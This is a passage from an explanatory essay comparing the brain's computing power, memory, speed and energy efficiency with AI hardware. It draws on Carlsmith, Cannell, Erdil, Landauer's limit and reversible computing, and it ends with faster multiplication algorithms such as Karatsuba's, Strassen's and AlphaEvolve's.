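A single chip can already match the central estimate in raw arithmetic speed. The H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, does about 1e15 FLOP/s, and newer chips do several times more. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could do 1e20 FLOP/s, equivalent to 100,000 brains at that estimate. If a brain needs 1e18 FLOP/s, the data centre is equivalent to 100 brains. It would fall short of one brain only if a brain needs about 1e21 FLOP/s.

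A computer also has to store the brain's connections. Cannell's figure of a quadrillion bits comes to 125 terabytes, while an H100 has 0.08 terabytes of fast memory. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation without enough memory to store its synapses, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

The third requirement is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch stored numbers. The bandwidth needed depends heavily on how the simulation works. Some simulations update every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a signal has arrived.

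| Resource | One brain | One H100 | H100s per brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1e15 FLOP/s | 1e15 FLOP/s | 1 |
| Memory | 125 terabytes | 0.08 terabytes | About 1,600 |
| Bandwidth, if every synapse is updated each millisecond | 125,000 terabytes a second | 3.35 terabytes a second | About 37,000 |

By these figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s can do as much arithmetic as 100,000 brains, but it has the memory of only about 60 and enough bandwidth for two or three.

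Software can relieve the shortage of bandwidth. A program that looks up only the synapses that receive a signal needs far less bandwidth, although current chips are inefficient at such scattered lookups. Chips can also run many copies of the same brain together, fetching each synapse's data once and using it for every copy. According to *Brain Efficiency*, a 2021 chip could do enough arithmetic for a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory, so someone who bought 1,000 chips to get the memory could run 1,000 copies. Sharing works best while the copies are identical. If each copy keeps learning, their synapses diverge, and the chips have to store and fetch the differences separately.

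### Learning over a lifetime and over evolution

Training a system takes far more calculation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 1e10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 1e19 to train.

Growing up is the nearest thing a person has to training. A brain that computes at 1e15 FLOP/s does 1e24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI, estimates that training took about 2e25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 5e26 for xAI's Grok 4, which is 20 and 500 times what the brain does by age 32. These ratios change a great deal if the brain estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s is wrong.

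| If the brain computes at | 32 years take | GPT-4's training equals | Grok 4's training equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 FLOP/s | 1e22 FLOP | 2,000 lifetimes | 50,000 lifetimes |
| 1e15 FLOP/s | 1e24 FLOP | 20 lifetimes | 500 lifetimes |
| 1e18 FLOP/s | 1e27 FLOP | One fiftieth of a lifetime | Half a lifetime |
| 1e21 FLOP/s | 1e30 FLOP | One 50,000th of a lifetime | One 2,000th of a lifetime |

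If 1e15 is about right, developers already use much more computation to train a model than a person uses to grow up and learn a profession. So where such a model still does worse than people, a lack of computation is unlikely to be the reason. The model probably needs better methods or different data.

If the estimate is 1,000 times too low, Grok 4's training used half a human lifetime's worth of computation, and GPT-4's used much less. Too little computation could then explain some of these models' weaknesses. But developers would need only twice as much as Grok 4 used to reach a full lifetime, so the shortfall would delay machines without stopping them at the human level. If the brain performs 1e21 FLOP/s, they would need 2,000 times as much, which is a far more serious obstacle.

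The lifetime figure leaves out evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years to produce a brain that can learn so much in 32 years. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, estimated in a 2020 report on AI timelines that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history together did about 1e41 FLOP. That is 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4. If developers had to repeat all of it, no hardware now in prospect would be enough.

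AI developers probably don't have to repeat all of evolution's computing. Much of it went on small animals that never came close to human intelligence. Natural selection is also slow, because an animal's life affects it only through the number of descendants the animal leaves. Training adjusts a network after every batch of examples, and the network's designers can borrow ideas from brains that already exist. Current models can write working programs after training that used far less than a trillionth of evolution's computing, so machines can gain at least some human abilities without repeating it.

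### Could a machine think 10,000 times faster?

Premise 2 also covers speed. The claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that machines could think 10,000 times faster than people already allows for a thousand sequential transistor steps per neural pulse. The book's online supplement justifies the thousand steps by supposing that a pulse's effect depends on 999 interactions along its path, each of which has to wait for the one before. It describes this assumption as generous, because the brain does most of its work in parallel.

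One pulse may well represent far more than a thousand operations, as critics have objected, but this affects the amount of hardware needed more than the speed. A machine with enough hardware can do a million multiplications at the same time. Only operations that need the results of earlier ones must take longer.

A more serious objection, which Ege Erdil makes in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), is that no useful step of thought happens in a billionth of a second. On the A100, a chip from 2020, even a tiny matrix multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds, because the chip had to fetch data and start the job. An efficient one took about 100 microseconds. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical model might need 200 such multiplications in a row for each token. That takes 20 milliseconds, or more than 20 million ticks of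 the chip's clock, so the model produces 50 tokens a second.

Erdil concluded that the models of the time did not think meaningfully faster than people. But the limit of 50 tokens a second came from ordinary hardware. Groq and Cerebras, which build chips with very short delays, have run some language models at more than 1,000 tokens a second. Gwern, in *llms can be faster*, uses systems like these to imagine an AI that is much faster than a person without being much smarter, and notes that no law of nature limits machines to the speed of human thought.

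Much higher speeds may be physically possible. In a comment on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips imagined hardware with a separate multiplier for each of a model's 175 billion connections. It would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as one H100, and he thought it could run about a million times faster than the brain's circuits.

Erdil called this speculative. He calculated that a chip with 1e15 multipliers would cover about two square kilometres. Even at the speed of light, signals could keep its parts in step only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer replied that the parts of modern chips don't all have to stay in step. But he didn't expect anyone to build such a machine, because slower hardware shared by many users is worth more for the same silicon and power.

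### Speed and copies draw on the same budget

Cannell objects in *Brain Efficiency* that speed competes with memory. A given energy supply limits how much information a machine can move each second, so a designer can run a large memory slowly or a small memory quickly. Cannell thinks the large, slow memory is more powerful, because a system that learns has to store what it has experienced.

By his figures, running a brain-like device a million times faster would raise its power use from 10 watts to 10 megawatts. A data centre can supply 10 megawatts, but nobody could cool a device using that much power in a space the size of a skull. The same power could instead run a million copies at normal speed.

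The same trade-off applies to compute:

number of copies × speed-up × FLOP/s per brain = total FLOP/s

If a brain needs 1e15 FLOP/s, the data centre with 1e20 FLOP/s could run 100,000 copies at human speed or ten copies at 10,000 times human speed. If a brain needs 1e18, the same data centre could run 100 copies at human speed or one copy at 100 times human speed, but it could not run even one at 10,000 times. The formula covers only arithmetic, so limits on memory and bandwidth could reduce these numbers further. The claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may therefore be correct about transistors but still require more hardware than anyone has.

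Copies and speed are useful for different things. A thousand copies can each read a different set of medical records, but they can't finish a proof a thousand times sooner if every step depends on the one before. One very fast thinker would be better for the proof. Copies also lose time explaining their results to each other.

Developers can trade quality for speed too. A network with fewer layers answers sooner, but usually less well. An AI can also reach human ability while being slower than a person. Erdil gives the example of chess programs in 1997, which, on ordinary computers, needed far more time to play as well as the best humans. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to match the world champion, Garry Kasparov, at normal speed.

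### Why output speed doesn't measure thinking speed

How much faster machines are than people depends on the task. People read about four words a second and speak two or three. Erdil puts a quick typist at about one word a second and a language model that writes 50 tokens a second at about 20. Computers multiply long numbers more than ten billion times faster than people do.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. A good typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Each character of English carries about one bit, because the text before it makes it easy to guess.

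At 1e15 FLOP/s, the brain does 1e14 FLOP for every bit it outputs. Erdil estimates that running a leading language model of early 2024 took 1e11 to 1e12 FLOP per token, and a token carries perhaps four bits. The brain therefore does at least several hundred times as much computation per bit of output. Much of the brain's computation is used for seeing, moving and keeping track of the surroundings, and some is used for thought that never leads to words.

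Output speed also doesn't account for how much output a task takes. A mathematician may think for a week and then write three lines, while a language model may write thousands of tokens of working for a problem that a person can solve at a glance. It is better to compare how long each takes to finish the same task to the same standard, although this also varies by task.

### Copying a brain

Even if researchers never find better algorithms than the brain's, defenders of premise 2 can appeal to whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to reproduce its workings on a computer. People could run the copy faster than the original, or run many copies, without understanding how the brain thinks.

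How much computing a brain emulation needs depends on its level of detail. Carlsmith reports rough estimates that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made in 2008. Dividing them by 1e15 gives the number of H100s needed for the arithmetic alone.

| What the emulation reproduces | FLOP/s at human speed | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of groups of neurons | 1e15 | 1 |
| Pulses of individual neurons | 1e18 | 1,000 |
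| The chemistry inside cells | 1e25 | 10 billion |
| The behaviour of single molecules | 1e43 | 1e28 |

In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants thought the necessary detail lay somewhere between individual pulses and cell chemistry. The participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists, and the range they chose is enormous. At the lower end, a large data centre could run an emulation at up to 100 times human speed, and 10,000 times human speed would take ten million H100s. At the upper end, no existing hardware could run even one emulation at human speed.

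Scanning a brain is a harder problem than building the hardware to simulate it. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists mapped their connections in the 1980s. Yet Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of its nervous system's biological behaviour. Lack of computing power didn't seem to be the main obstacle. Researchers have since mapped the roughly 140,000 neurons of an adult fruit fly, but the human brain has about 600,000 times as many. A map of connections also doesn't show exactly how strong each synapse is or how it changes with experience.

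Dettmers also argues that brain simulations can produce activity that resembles recordings from real brains, but that this doesn't show the activity performs any function. He would take a simulation of the visual system seriously as evidence if it could recognise objects. An emulation of a whole person would have to pass much harder tests, such as remembering that person's life and learning new things from day to day.

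If all this worked, an emulated mathematician running at 10,000 times human speed could do 30 years of work in a little over a day. But the emulation would have the same talents and blind spots as the original, so it might never solve some problems, however long it worked on them.

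## Energy: how close the brain is to physical limits

Machines can do more computing than a brain only if someone supplies the power. Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain already does nearly as much computing with each joule (the energy a one-watt device uses in a second) as physics allows an ordinary computer to do. If he is right, machines that compute the way brains do can't do much more thinking with the same power. Other estimates put the brain's efficiency a hundred million times below the limit, and much of the disagreement is about which limit to use.

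### The least energy needed to erase a bit

A bit has two possible values, 0 and 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that this must release a minimum amount of heat. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. For W equally likely states it equals k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, and an erased bit has none.
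2. Total entropy never falls, so the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the bit loses.
3. Adding entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes heat equal to T times the entropy added. Erasing the bit therefore releases at least kT ln 2.

Body temperature is about 310 kelvin, which gives

1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3e-21 joules.

Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, considers this little more than a restatement of what temperature means, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020). In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute cautions that the simple formula assumes two equally likely states and surroundings at a single temperature, but he still accepts it for a rough calculation about the brain.

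Brains and all ordinary chips compute irreversibly, which means they discard information. For example, a program that adds two eight-bit numbers, keeps an eight-bit sum and discards the originals has erased eight bits.

### How far the brain seems to be from the limit

At 20 watts and 1e14 to 1e15 synaptic operations a second, the brain's energy use per operation is

20 / 1e14 = 2e-13 joules, or

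20 / 1e15 = 2e-14 joules.

These figures are about 70 million and 7 million times the Landauer limit for one bit.

Calculations for single neurons give similar results. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014), in *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit*, treat the neuron's membrane as a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Charging it from its resting voltage to the point where it fires takes about 2.7e-13 joules. If each pulse carries six bits, that is 4.5e-14 joules per bit, which they put at 17 million times the limit. They add that the true figure is about 100 times higher, because this calculation omits leaks and the signals that inhibit the neuron. According to *Brain activity and cognition*, Simon Laughlin and his colleagues found that blowflies use around 5e-14 joules per bit of visual information.

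Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has used a gap of this kind as evidence that evolution left the brain far from optimal. He claims that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the physical limit at its temperature. He attributes this to the thousands of ions, or charged atoms, that a neuron must pump back across each stretch of its membrane before it can fire again. He contrasts the brain with ATP synthase, an enzyme that supplies cells with usable energy. The enzyme may be close to 100 percent efficient, but evolution has had over 1.5 billion years to refine it. His figure for the brain is smaller than the ratios above, and would match them if each synaptic operation were equivalent to 13 to 130 bit erasures.

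All these ratios depend on how much computation a synapse performs with each signal. If one synaptic operation does the work of thousands of bit erasures, comparing it with a single erasure makes the brain look more wasteful than it is.

### Cannell's calculation of the minimum

Cannell tries to work out how much energy any conventional device would need to do what synapses and nerve fibres do.

Random heat motion can flip a bit, and this happens more often when a device uses less energy to hold the bit. If that energy is E, the chance of an error is roughly e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Physicists usually give such small energies in electronvolts, each of which is about 1.6e-19 joules.

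| Energy per bit, at room temperature | Compared with the Landauer limit | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 electronvolts | About the same | About 1 in 2 |
| 0.1 electronvolts | About 6 times | About 1 in 100 |
| 1 electronvolt | About 55 times | Less than 1 in 1e16 |

By this account, a device working at the Landauer limit would be useless because its bits would be right only about half the time.

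Next comes the synapse. Cannell treats its job as multiplying the incoming signal by the strength of the connection. The result is analogue, meaning that the synapse represents it by an amount of charge instead of a string of bits. Charge consists of separate carriers, such as ions, and their number varies at random. The variation grows with the square root of the number, so each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many carriers. For eight bits, enough to tell 256 levels apart, he calculates that a synapse needs about 100,000 carriers. At 0.1 electronvolts each, the minimum energy is

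100,000 × 0.1 electronvolts = 1.6e-15 joules per operation.

At 1e14 to 1e15 operations a second, this comes to 0.16 to 1.6 watts for the whole brain, which he rounds to between 0.1 and 1 watt. He notes that the number of ions crossing the membrane at a typical synapse is about what this calculation predicts.

The last part is the wiring. Cannell pictures a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses up energy to pass a bit to the next. Reliable signalling takes about one electronvolt per tile, or roughly 1e-19 joules per bit per nanometre. His result corresponds to about a billion metres of nerve fibre, or 1e18 nanometres, carrying an average of ten bits a second:

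1e18 × 10 × 1e-19 = 1 watt.

Less reliable signals could bring this down to 0.1 watts.

Cannell's estimates for synapses and wiring add up to a minimum of 0.2 to 2 watts. He assumes the brain actually uses 10 watts and concludes that the brain is probably within an order of magnitude or so of the limit for a device of its size. His figures put the brain's consumption at 5 to 50 times the minimum, or 10 to 100 times with the usual estimate of 20 watts, so his conclusion holds best if the minimum is near 2 watts. He also accepts that a much smaller device could do better, perhaps by a few orders of magnitude, because its wires would be shorter.

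He also makes an indirect argument. By his estimate, the graphics chips of 2021 were within one or two orders of magnitude of their limits. The brain does a similar amount of computing on about a thirtieth of the power, so he concludes that it must be close to the limit too. This argument depends on an estimate of the brain's computing that could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### Does a synapse need so many ions?

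Cannell's claims led to a long online discussion in 2023, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. One critic pointed out that sending a single signal across a synapse takes about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries the signal, and the cell then has to collect these molecules again. Thousands of ions also flow through the membrane, and pumps have to move them back. The critic could not see how this process could be within even a factor of a thousand of the physical limit.

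Cannell answered that a synapse does several jobs at once. It stores the strength of a connection, decodes the timing of incoming pulses, multiplies, and adjusts that strength as the brain learns. He agreed that the brain would be hugely wasteful if each synapse did only a single one-bit operation. The critic replied that none of these jobs explained why the work needed 10,000 molecules.

The number of carriers a synapse needs depends mainly on its precision. Cannell chose eight bits partly because artificial networks seem to need five to eight bits per connection to learn, but the measurements he cites from the hippocampus, an area important for memory, average about five. Each bit removed cuts the carriers needed to a quarter, so five bits would need 1/64 as many as eight. The minimum power for all the brain's synapses would then fall from 0.16–1.6 watts to 0.0025–0.025 watts. Cannell expects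 most synapses to be less precise than eight bits, but he thinks the most precise ones use most of the energy, so the average would fall much less. This argument holds only if a fair share of synapses reach eight bits.

DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, questions the need for analogue multiplication at all. Two eight-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so a digital device that multiplied them and erased both would have to release at most

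16 × 0.02 = 0.32 electronvolts.

DaemonicSigil puts Cannell's analogue version at about 6,000 electronvolts, almost 20,000 times as much. The post also disputes that reliability requires losing extra energy. A device may need one electronvolt to hold a bit securely, but in principle it can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, losing only kT ln 2.

Cannell called the figure of 0.32 electronvolts per multiplication nonsense, because conventional chips lose all the energy they use to hold a bit, and a real multiplier contains many switches and wires. Both sides have a point, because they are calculating different limits. Thermodynamics allows a multiplication for 0.32 electronvolts, but nobody knows how to build a practical machine that comes near that figure.

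DaemonicSigil objects that Cannell's headline presents engineering judgements as consequences of the laws of thermodynamics. When another commenter made much the same point, Cannell agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation". He means irreversible computing of the kind people can build now, and he accepts that exotic machines could eventually beat the brain. The organiser of the prize was unimpressed by objections that rely on such machines, because *Brain Efficiency* clearly excludes them. That is fair to Cannell, but a proof that no machine could ever be much more efficient than a brain would have to rule out exotic machines too.

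### Wires and cooling

The same objection applies to the energy used by wiring. Moving a bit, unlike erasing one, requires no minimum amount of energy. DaemonicSigil's example is a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Light in an optical fibre and currents in superconductors come close to this. Cannell replies that light waves are about a thousand times too big to replace the tiny wires on a chip, and that superconducting chips are even less practical. DaemonicSigil thinks Cannell dismisses superconductors too quickly, since some already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

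Even some ordinary copper cable uses less energy than Cannell's formula predicts. The formula gives about 1e-13 joules per bit per millimetre at one volt, which fits the wires on chips well. But a commenter on *Brain Efficiency* noted that an Ethernet cable can carry ten billion bits a second over 100 metres with 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2e-15 to 5e-15 joules per bit per millimetre, or 20 to 50 times less. The formula therefore seems to describe one common type of wire, and is not a law for all electrical signals.

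A smaller brain would waste less energy because its wires would be shorter, but Cannell argues that heat limits how far a brain could shrink. He estimates the temperature with the formula for an object that loses heat only by radiation. Without active cooling, a brain giving off 10 watts would reach about 90 degrees Celsius, and one a tenth as wide would reach about 900 degrees at the same power.

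Critics object that blood cools the brain, and a metal heatsink and moving air cool a chip, so neither depends on radiation. These methods carry the heat to a larger surface elsewhere, so a small device can have a very large radiator. One commenter calculated that water flowing at 100 metres a second through pipes with a total cross-section of 100 square centimetres could remove 400 megawatts. The arithmetic is correct, although pushing water that fast through a dense chip would be very hard. Another critic argued that shrinking a device might not heat it up, because shorter wires use less power and the heat has less distance to travel. Cannell doubts this because a given amount of coolant can absorb only so much heat, but he has also said the point isn't central to his case.

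The dispute over cooling affects how small an efficient computer could be, but it matters little for a data centre, which can spread its chips over several buildings.

### Energy audits of the cortex

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separate the energy neurons use to combine their inputs from the energy they use to send signals. The preprint of their energy audit, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. These figures depend on how the audit divides the work between computation and communication. An earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), put communication at only a little over 20 times computation.

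Levy and Calvert still find that a neuron's computation falls short of the physical ideal, the Landauer limit, by a factor of 1e8. But evolution may have tuned neurons well, given the energy they need to communicate. By Levy and Calvert's calculation, a neuron gets the most bits per joule if about 2,000 incoming signals are enough to make it fire, and a separate estimate puts the actual number at about 2,500.

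One small part of the process may come much closer to the physical limit. Levy and colleagues calculate that an average incoming signal shifts a neuron's voltage by about as much as random heat noise does. They suggest that the last step before the neuron fires could use close to kT ln 2 of energy per bit, and that communication inside the cell accounts for 99.998 percent of the energy the cell uses. This is a prediction about one molecular event, though, and the brain still needs energy for everything else.

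Riedel and Wolpert both doubt that the brain as a whole is near the limit. Riedel points to the nerves that make a leg kick, which use far more energy than the few bits in the signal require. In other cases, cells use billions of molecules to send roughly five bits. Wolpert compares neurons with the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, which he calculates is only about 100 times less efficient than the limit. He expects neurons to be much worse but says he doesn't know. He also thinks that an organ that uses as much energy as the brain does has probably been heavily optimised.

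Two papers reach the opposite conclusion. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, put the power that the brain uses for computing and communication at only 1.26 times the Landauer limit. They simulate networks of up to 15,600 neurons, arranged in spheres to save energy, and scale the results up to a brain that does 6.24e18 FLOP/s, about 6,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate of 1e15. If Carlsmith's estimate is right, the same calculation would put the power at about 8,000 times the limit. The neurons in one of their small networks fire 167 times a second, roughly a thousand times Lennie's energy-based estimate for the cortex.

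*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) estimates that the cortex performs 1.2e21 operations a second. It counts tiny movements inside ion channels as elementary logical operations that each use the Landauer minimum energy, a definition that makes the cortex efficient almost by assumption. The paper doesn't establish that thinking depends on each of these movements, and a machine might do the same thinking without most of them.

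### How efficient ordinary chips could become

For AI, the limits of chips matter more than the limits of neurons. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how far the standard kind of chip could improve. They add up two costs:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (energy to charge the wires)

Ho and colleagues consider multiplications of four-bit numbers, which take the least energy. A bare four-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, and perhaps 30 of them switch during each operation. Real chips also need control circuits, so they allow for between 30 and 3,000 switches per operation. The voltage, the length of the wires and the energy per switch are also uncertain. They drew values at random from the plausible ranges and got a typical result of 4.7e15 operations per joule, uncertain by about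 a factor of five in either direction.

The H100 performs about 1.4e12 operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. The energy for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the ceiling for 16-bit numbers is 16 times lower than for four-bit ones, or 2.9e14 operations per joule. That is about 200 times the H100's efficiency. The energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, they would reach the ceiling about 21 years after the H100's release in 2022.

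This estimate gives Cannell some support. For eight-bit numbers, the ceiling corresponds to about 9e-16 joules per multiplication, within a factor of two of the 1.6e-15 joules he calculated for an analogue synapse. Two quite different methods therefore give similar minimums for a conventional device. But the brain uses 20 to 200 times as much energy per synaptic operation as an ideal chip would need for an eight-bit multiplication, which suggests that it is further from the minimum than he concludes.

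The comparison favours the chip, however, because the brain's figure includes all its wiring and upkeep, while the chip's covers only the wires inside its arithmetic units. Fetching numbers from memory can take far more energy than calculating with them. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers may take 2e-14 joules, and fetching them from memory 1.3e-9, about 64,000 times as much. The brain avoids most of this energy use by storing each connection's strength at the synapse that uses it. Cannell calculates that a graphics chip would need 300 kilowatts to read all the connections of a brain-sized network from memory 100 times a second, although chips can spread this energy use across many copies of the network by running them at once.

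Engineers have tried to save energy by copying the brain's layout. SpiNNaker is a computer designed to simulate networks of neurons that communicate by pulses. In early tests it used about 20 billionths of a joule for each signal at a synapse. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* tested it in 2018 on a realistic model of a small patch of cortex, where it used 5.9 millionths of a joule per signal. A conventional computing cluster used 5.8 millionths for the same job. Copying the brain's layout didn't bring SpiNNaker close to the brain's efficiency in that test. Cannell thinks analogue chips are more promising, but the designs he cites come close to the brain's efficiency only at a precision below four bits.

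| Device and operation | Energy in joules |
|---|---|
| Landauer limit, erasing one bit | 3e-21 |
| Ideal conventional chip, four-bit multiplication | 2e-16 |
| Ideal conventional chip, eight-bit multiplication | 9e-16 |
| Cannell's minimum for a synapse, eight bits | 1.6e-15 |
| Brain, one synaptic operation, counting all 20 watts | 2e-14 to 2e-13 |
| H100, 16-bit operation | 7e-13 |
| SpiNNaker, one signal at a synapse | 2e-8 to 6e-6 |

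The operations in the table are not equivalent, so differences of a factor of two or three mean little. Still, the brain is clearly more energy-efficient than the H100 and less efficient than an ideal conventional chip. All three use at least tens of thousands of times the Landauer limit for a single bit per operation.

### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing might get around the Landauer limit, since erasing a bit is the only operation that must use energy. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards. The physicist Charles Bennett showed how to do this without filling the memory with intermediate results. The machine completes the calculation, copies the answer, and then runs the steps in reverse until its working memory is back in its starting state. According to Riedel, this makes large calculations two or three times slower at worst.

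Wolpert thinks the energy savings disappear in practice, because reusing the machine requires erasing the old input and everything the machine stored during the calculation. Bennett's method seems to avoid erasing the intermediate results, because running the calculation backwards clears them from memory without erasing bits. The old input and answer must still be erased. Riedel replies that most interesting calculations produce far more intermediate results than input and output, so this remaining erasure would take little energy.

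The practical obstacles are bigger. Riedel says that current chips lose thousands of kT per operation for reasons other than erasing bits, so avoiding erasures would hardly reduce their power use. A reversible chip would also have to recover the electrical energy in its switches and wires, which Ho and colleagues describe as very challenging with standard technology. Cannell argues that small disturbances, which a conventional chip clears away at every step, build up in a reversible machine, and that correcting them requires erasing bits. He wrote in 2023 that the field consisted mainly of one researcher, Mike Frank, and some graduate students. Reversible computing shows that conventional chips don't set the final limit, but it can't be counted on for building AI soon.

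### More joules

Suppose that Cannell is completely right and no practical machine can do more computing per joule than the brain. The total would still depend on how many joules the machine gets. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. If its hardware were as efficient as a brain, it could do the work of

946,000,000 / 20 = 47.3 million brains.

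At a thousandth of the brain's efficiency, each brain's worth of computing would take 20 kilowatts, and the data centre could do the work of

946,000,000 / 20,000 = 47,300 brains.

It would fall below a single brain only if it were more than 47 million times less efficient. Cooling and networking use some of the power, but counting this would change these totals by much less than a factor of ten.

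The electricity would also be affordable. Using 20 kilowatts costs two dollars an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, about what industrial customers in the United States paid in 2023. A participant in the prize discussion noted that this is well below the minimum wage. The chips cost more than their electricity. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023, and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000.

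The same participant gave an example in which the brain's efficiency stays the same. If engineers learned to grow brain tissue in tanks, they could make brains much larger than any skull could hold, cool them with liquid and feed them as much as they needed. Nobody can do this today, and Cannell objects that such brains would take too long to train. But the example shows why a limit on the energy efficiency of neurons doesn't limit ability.

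Cannell largely accepts that energy costs are low compared with wages, but replies that energy still limits the number of machines. If each AI needed 20 kilowatts, 5 terawatts, his upper figure for the world's power production, would support only 250 million of them. This would limit the total work AI could do, but many of them could still be more capable than any person. Energy efficiency also matters more for robots, which have to carry their own power supply.

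A ceiling on energy efficiency would mainly affect what happens after machines match the brain. If hardware efficiency could still improve a millionfold, that alone could cut the energy AI needs by the same factor. If Ho and colleagues are right, conventional chips can improve only about a hundredfold. Further gains would then have to come from more power, unconventional hardware or programs that need fewer operations. Cannell expects little from better programs, because he thinks evolution refined the brain's ways of learning as well as its hardware.

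## Algorithms that do the same work with fewer steps

Cannell's doubt about better programs challenges premise 3, that some methods get more out of the same compute, data or evidence. In its simplest form, the premise means a machine could reach the same result with fewer operations. Mathematics has clear examples, because mathematicians can count the steps of a method exactly. Reasoning is harder to judge, because nobody can write down the brain's method and count its steps.

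### Multiplying large numbers

The schoolbook way to multiply two numbers is to multiply every digit of one by every digit of the other, so two 100-digit numbers take 100 × 100 = 10,000 digit products. At a Moscow seminar in 1960, the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov mentioned his conjecture that no method could do fundamentally better. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, proved him wrong within a week.

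Take 23 × 14. Write the first number as 10a + b and the second as 10c + d, so that a = 2, b = 3, c = 1 and d = 4. The product is

100ac + 10(ad + bc) + bd,

which seems to need four multiplications. Karatsuba noticed that

ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd.

Here ac = 2, bd = 12 and (a + b)(c + d) = 25, so the middle term is 25 − 2 − 12 = 11 and the answer is 200 + 110 + 12 = 322. This takes three multiplications and a few extra additions.

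To multiply longer numbers, the method splits each one in half and applies the same trick to each of the three smaller multiplications. Doubling the number of digits therefore triples the number of digit products, whereas the schoolbook method quadruples it. With the trick, the number of products for n digits grows as n to the power 1.585.

| Digits in each number | Schoolbook digit products | Karatsuba digit products |
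|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 9 |
| 100 | 10,000 | About 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | About 57,000 |

These counts leave out the extra additions and the work of splitting and recombining the numbers. Because of that work, the programming language Python uses the schoolbook method for numbers up to about 630 digits and Karatsuba's for longer ones. In 2019, David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method for multiplying n-digit numbers in which the number of steps grows as n × log n, but it is faster than the others only for numbers too long to have any practical use.

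According to OpenGenus' *Kolmogorov N^2 Conjecture [Disproved]*, mathematicians before Karatsuba believed the conjecture because they thought someone would already have found a better method if there was one. A common argument about AI resembles this reasoning. People had been multiplying for thousands of years, and Karatsuba's method needs only school algebra. Their brains could have carried it out, and they didn't use it earlier because they didn't know it.

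### Multiplying matrices

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Neural networks spend most of their operations multiplying matrices, so a faster method could matter a great deal for AI. The ordinary method needs eight multiplications for two 2×2 matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven, by adding and subtracting entries before multiplying them. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64.

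Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, reduced this to 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program, another program scores each new version, and the best versions are changed further. Novikov and colleagues describe the result as the first improvement on Strassen in this setting for 56 years. However, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, mention a similar result that others had announced earlier. They also showed how to multiply the matrices with 48 multiplications and no complex numbers.

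Saving one multiplication in 49 sounds trivial, but large matrices consist of blocks, and the saving applies again at every level. Two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns take six levels of 4×4 blocks:

Ordinary method: 64^6 ≈ 69 billion multiplications

Strassen: 49^6 ≈ 13.8 billion

New method: 48^6 ≈ 12.2 billion

The new method uses about 12 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. This figure leaves out additions, and the faster methods need more additions per multiplication.

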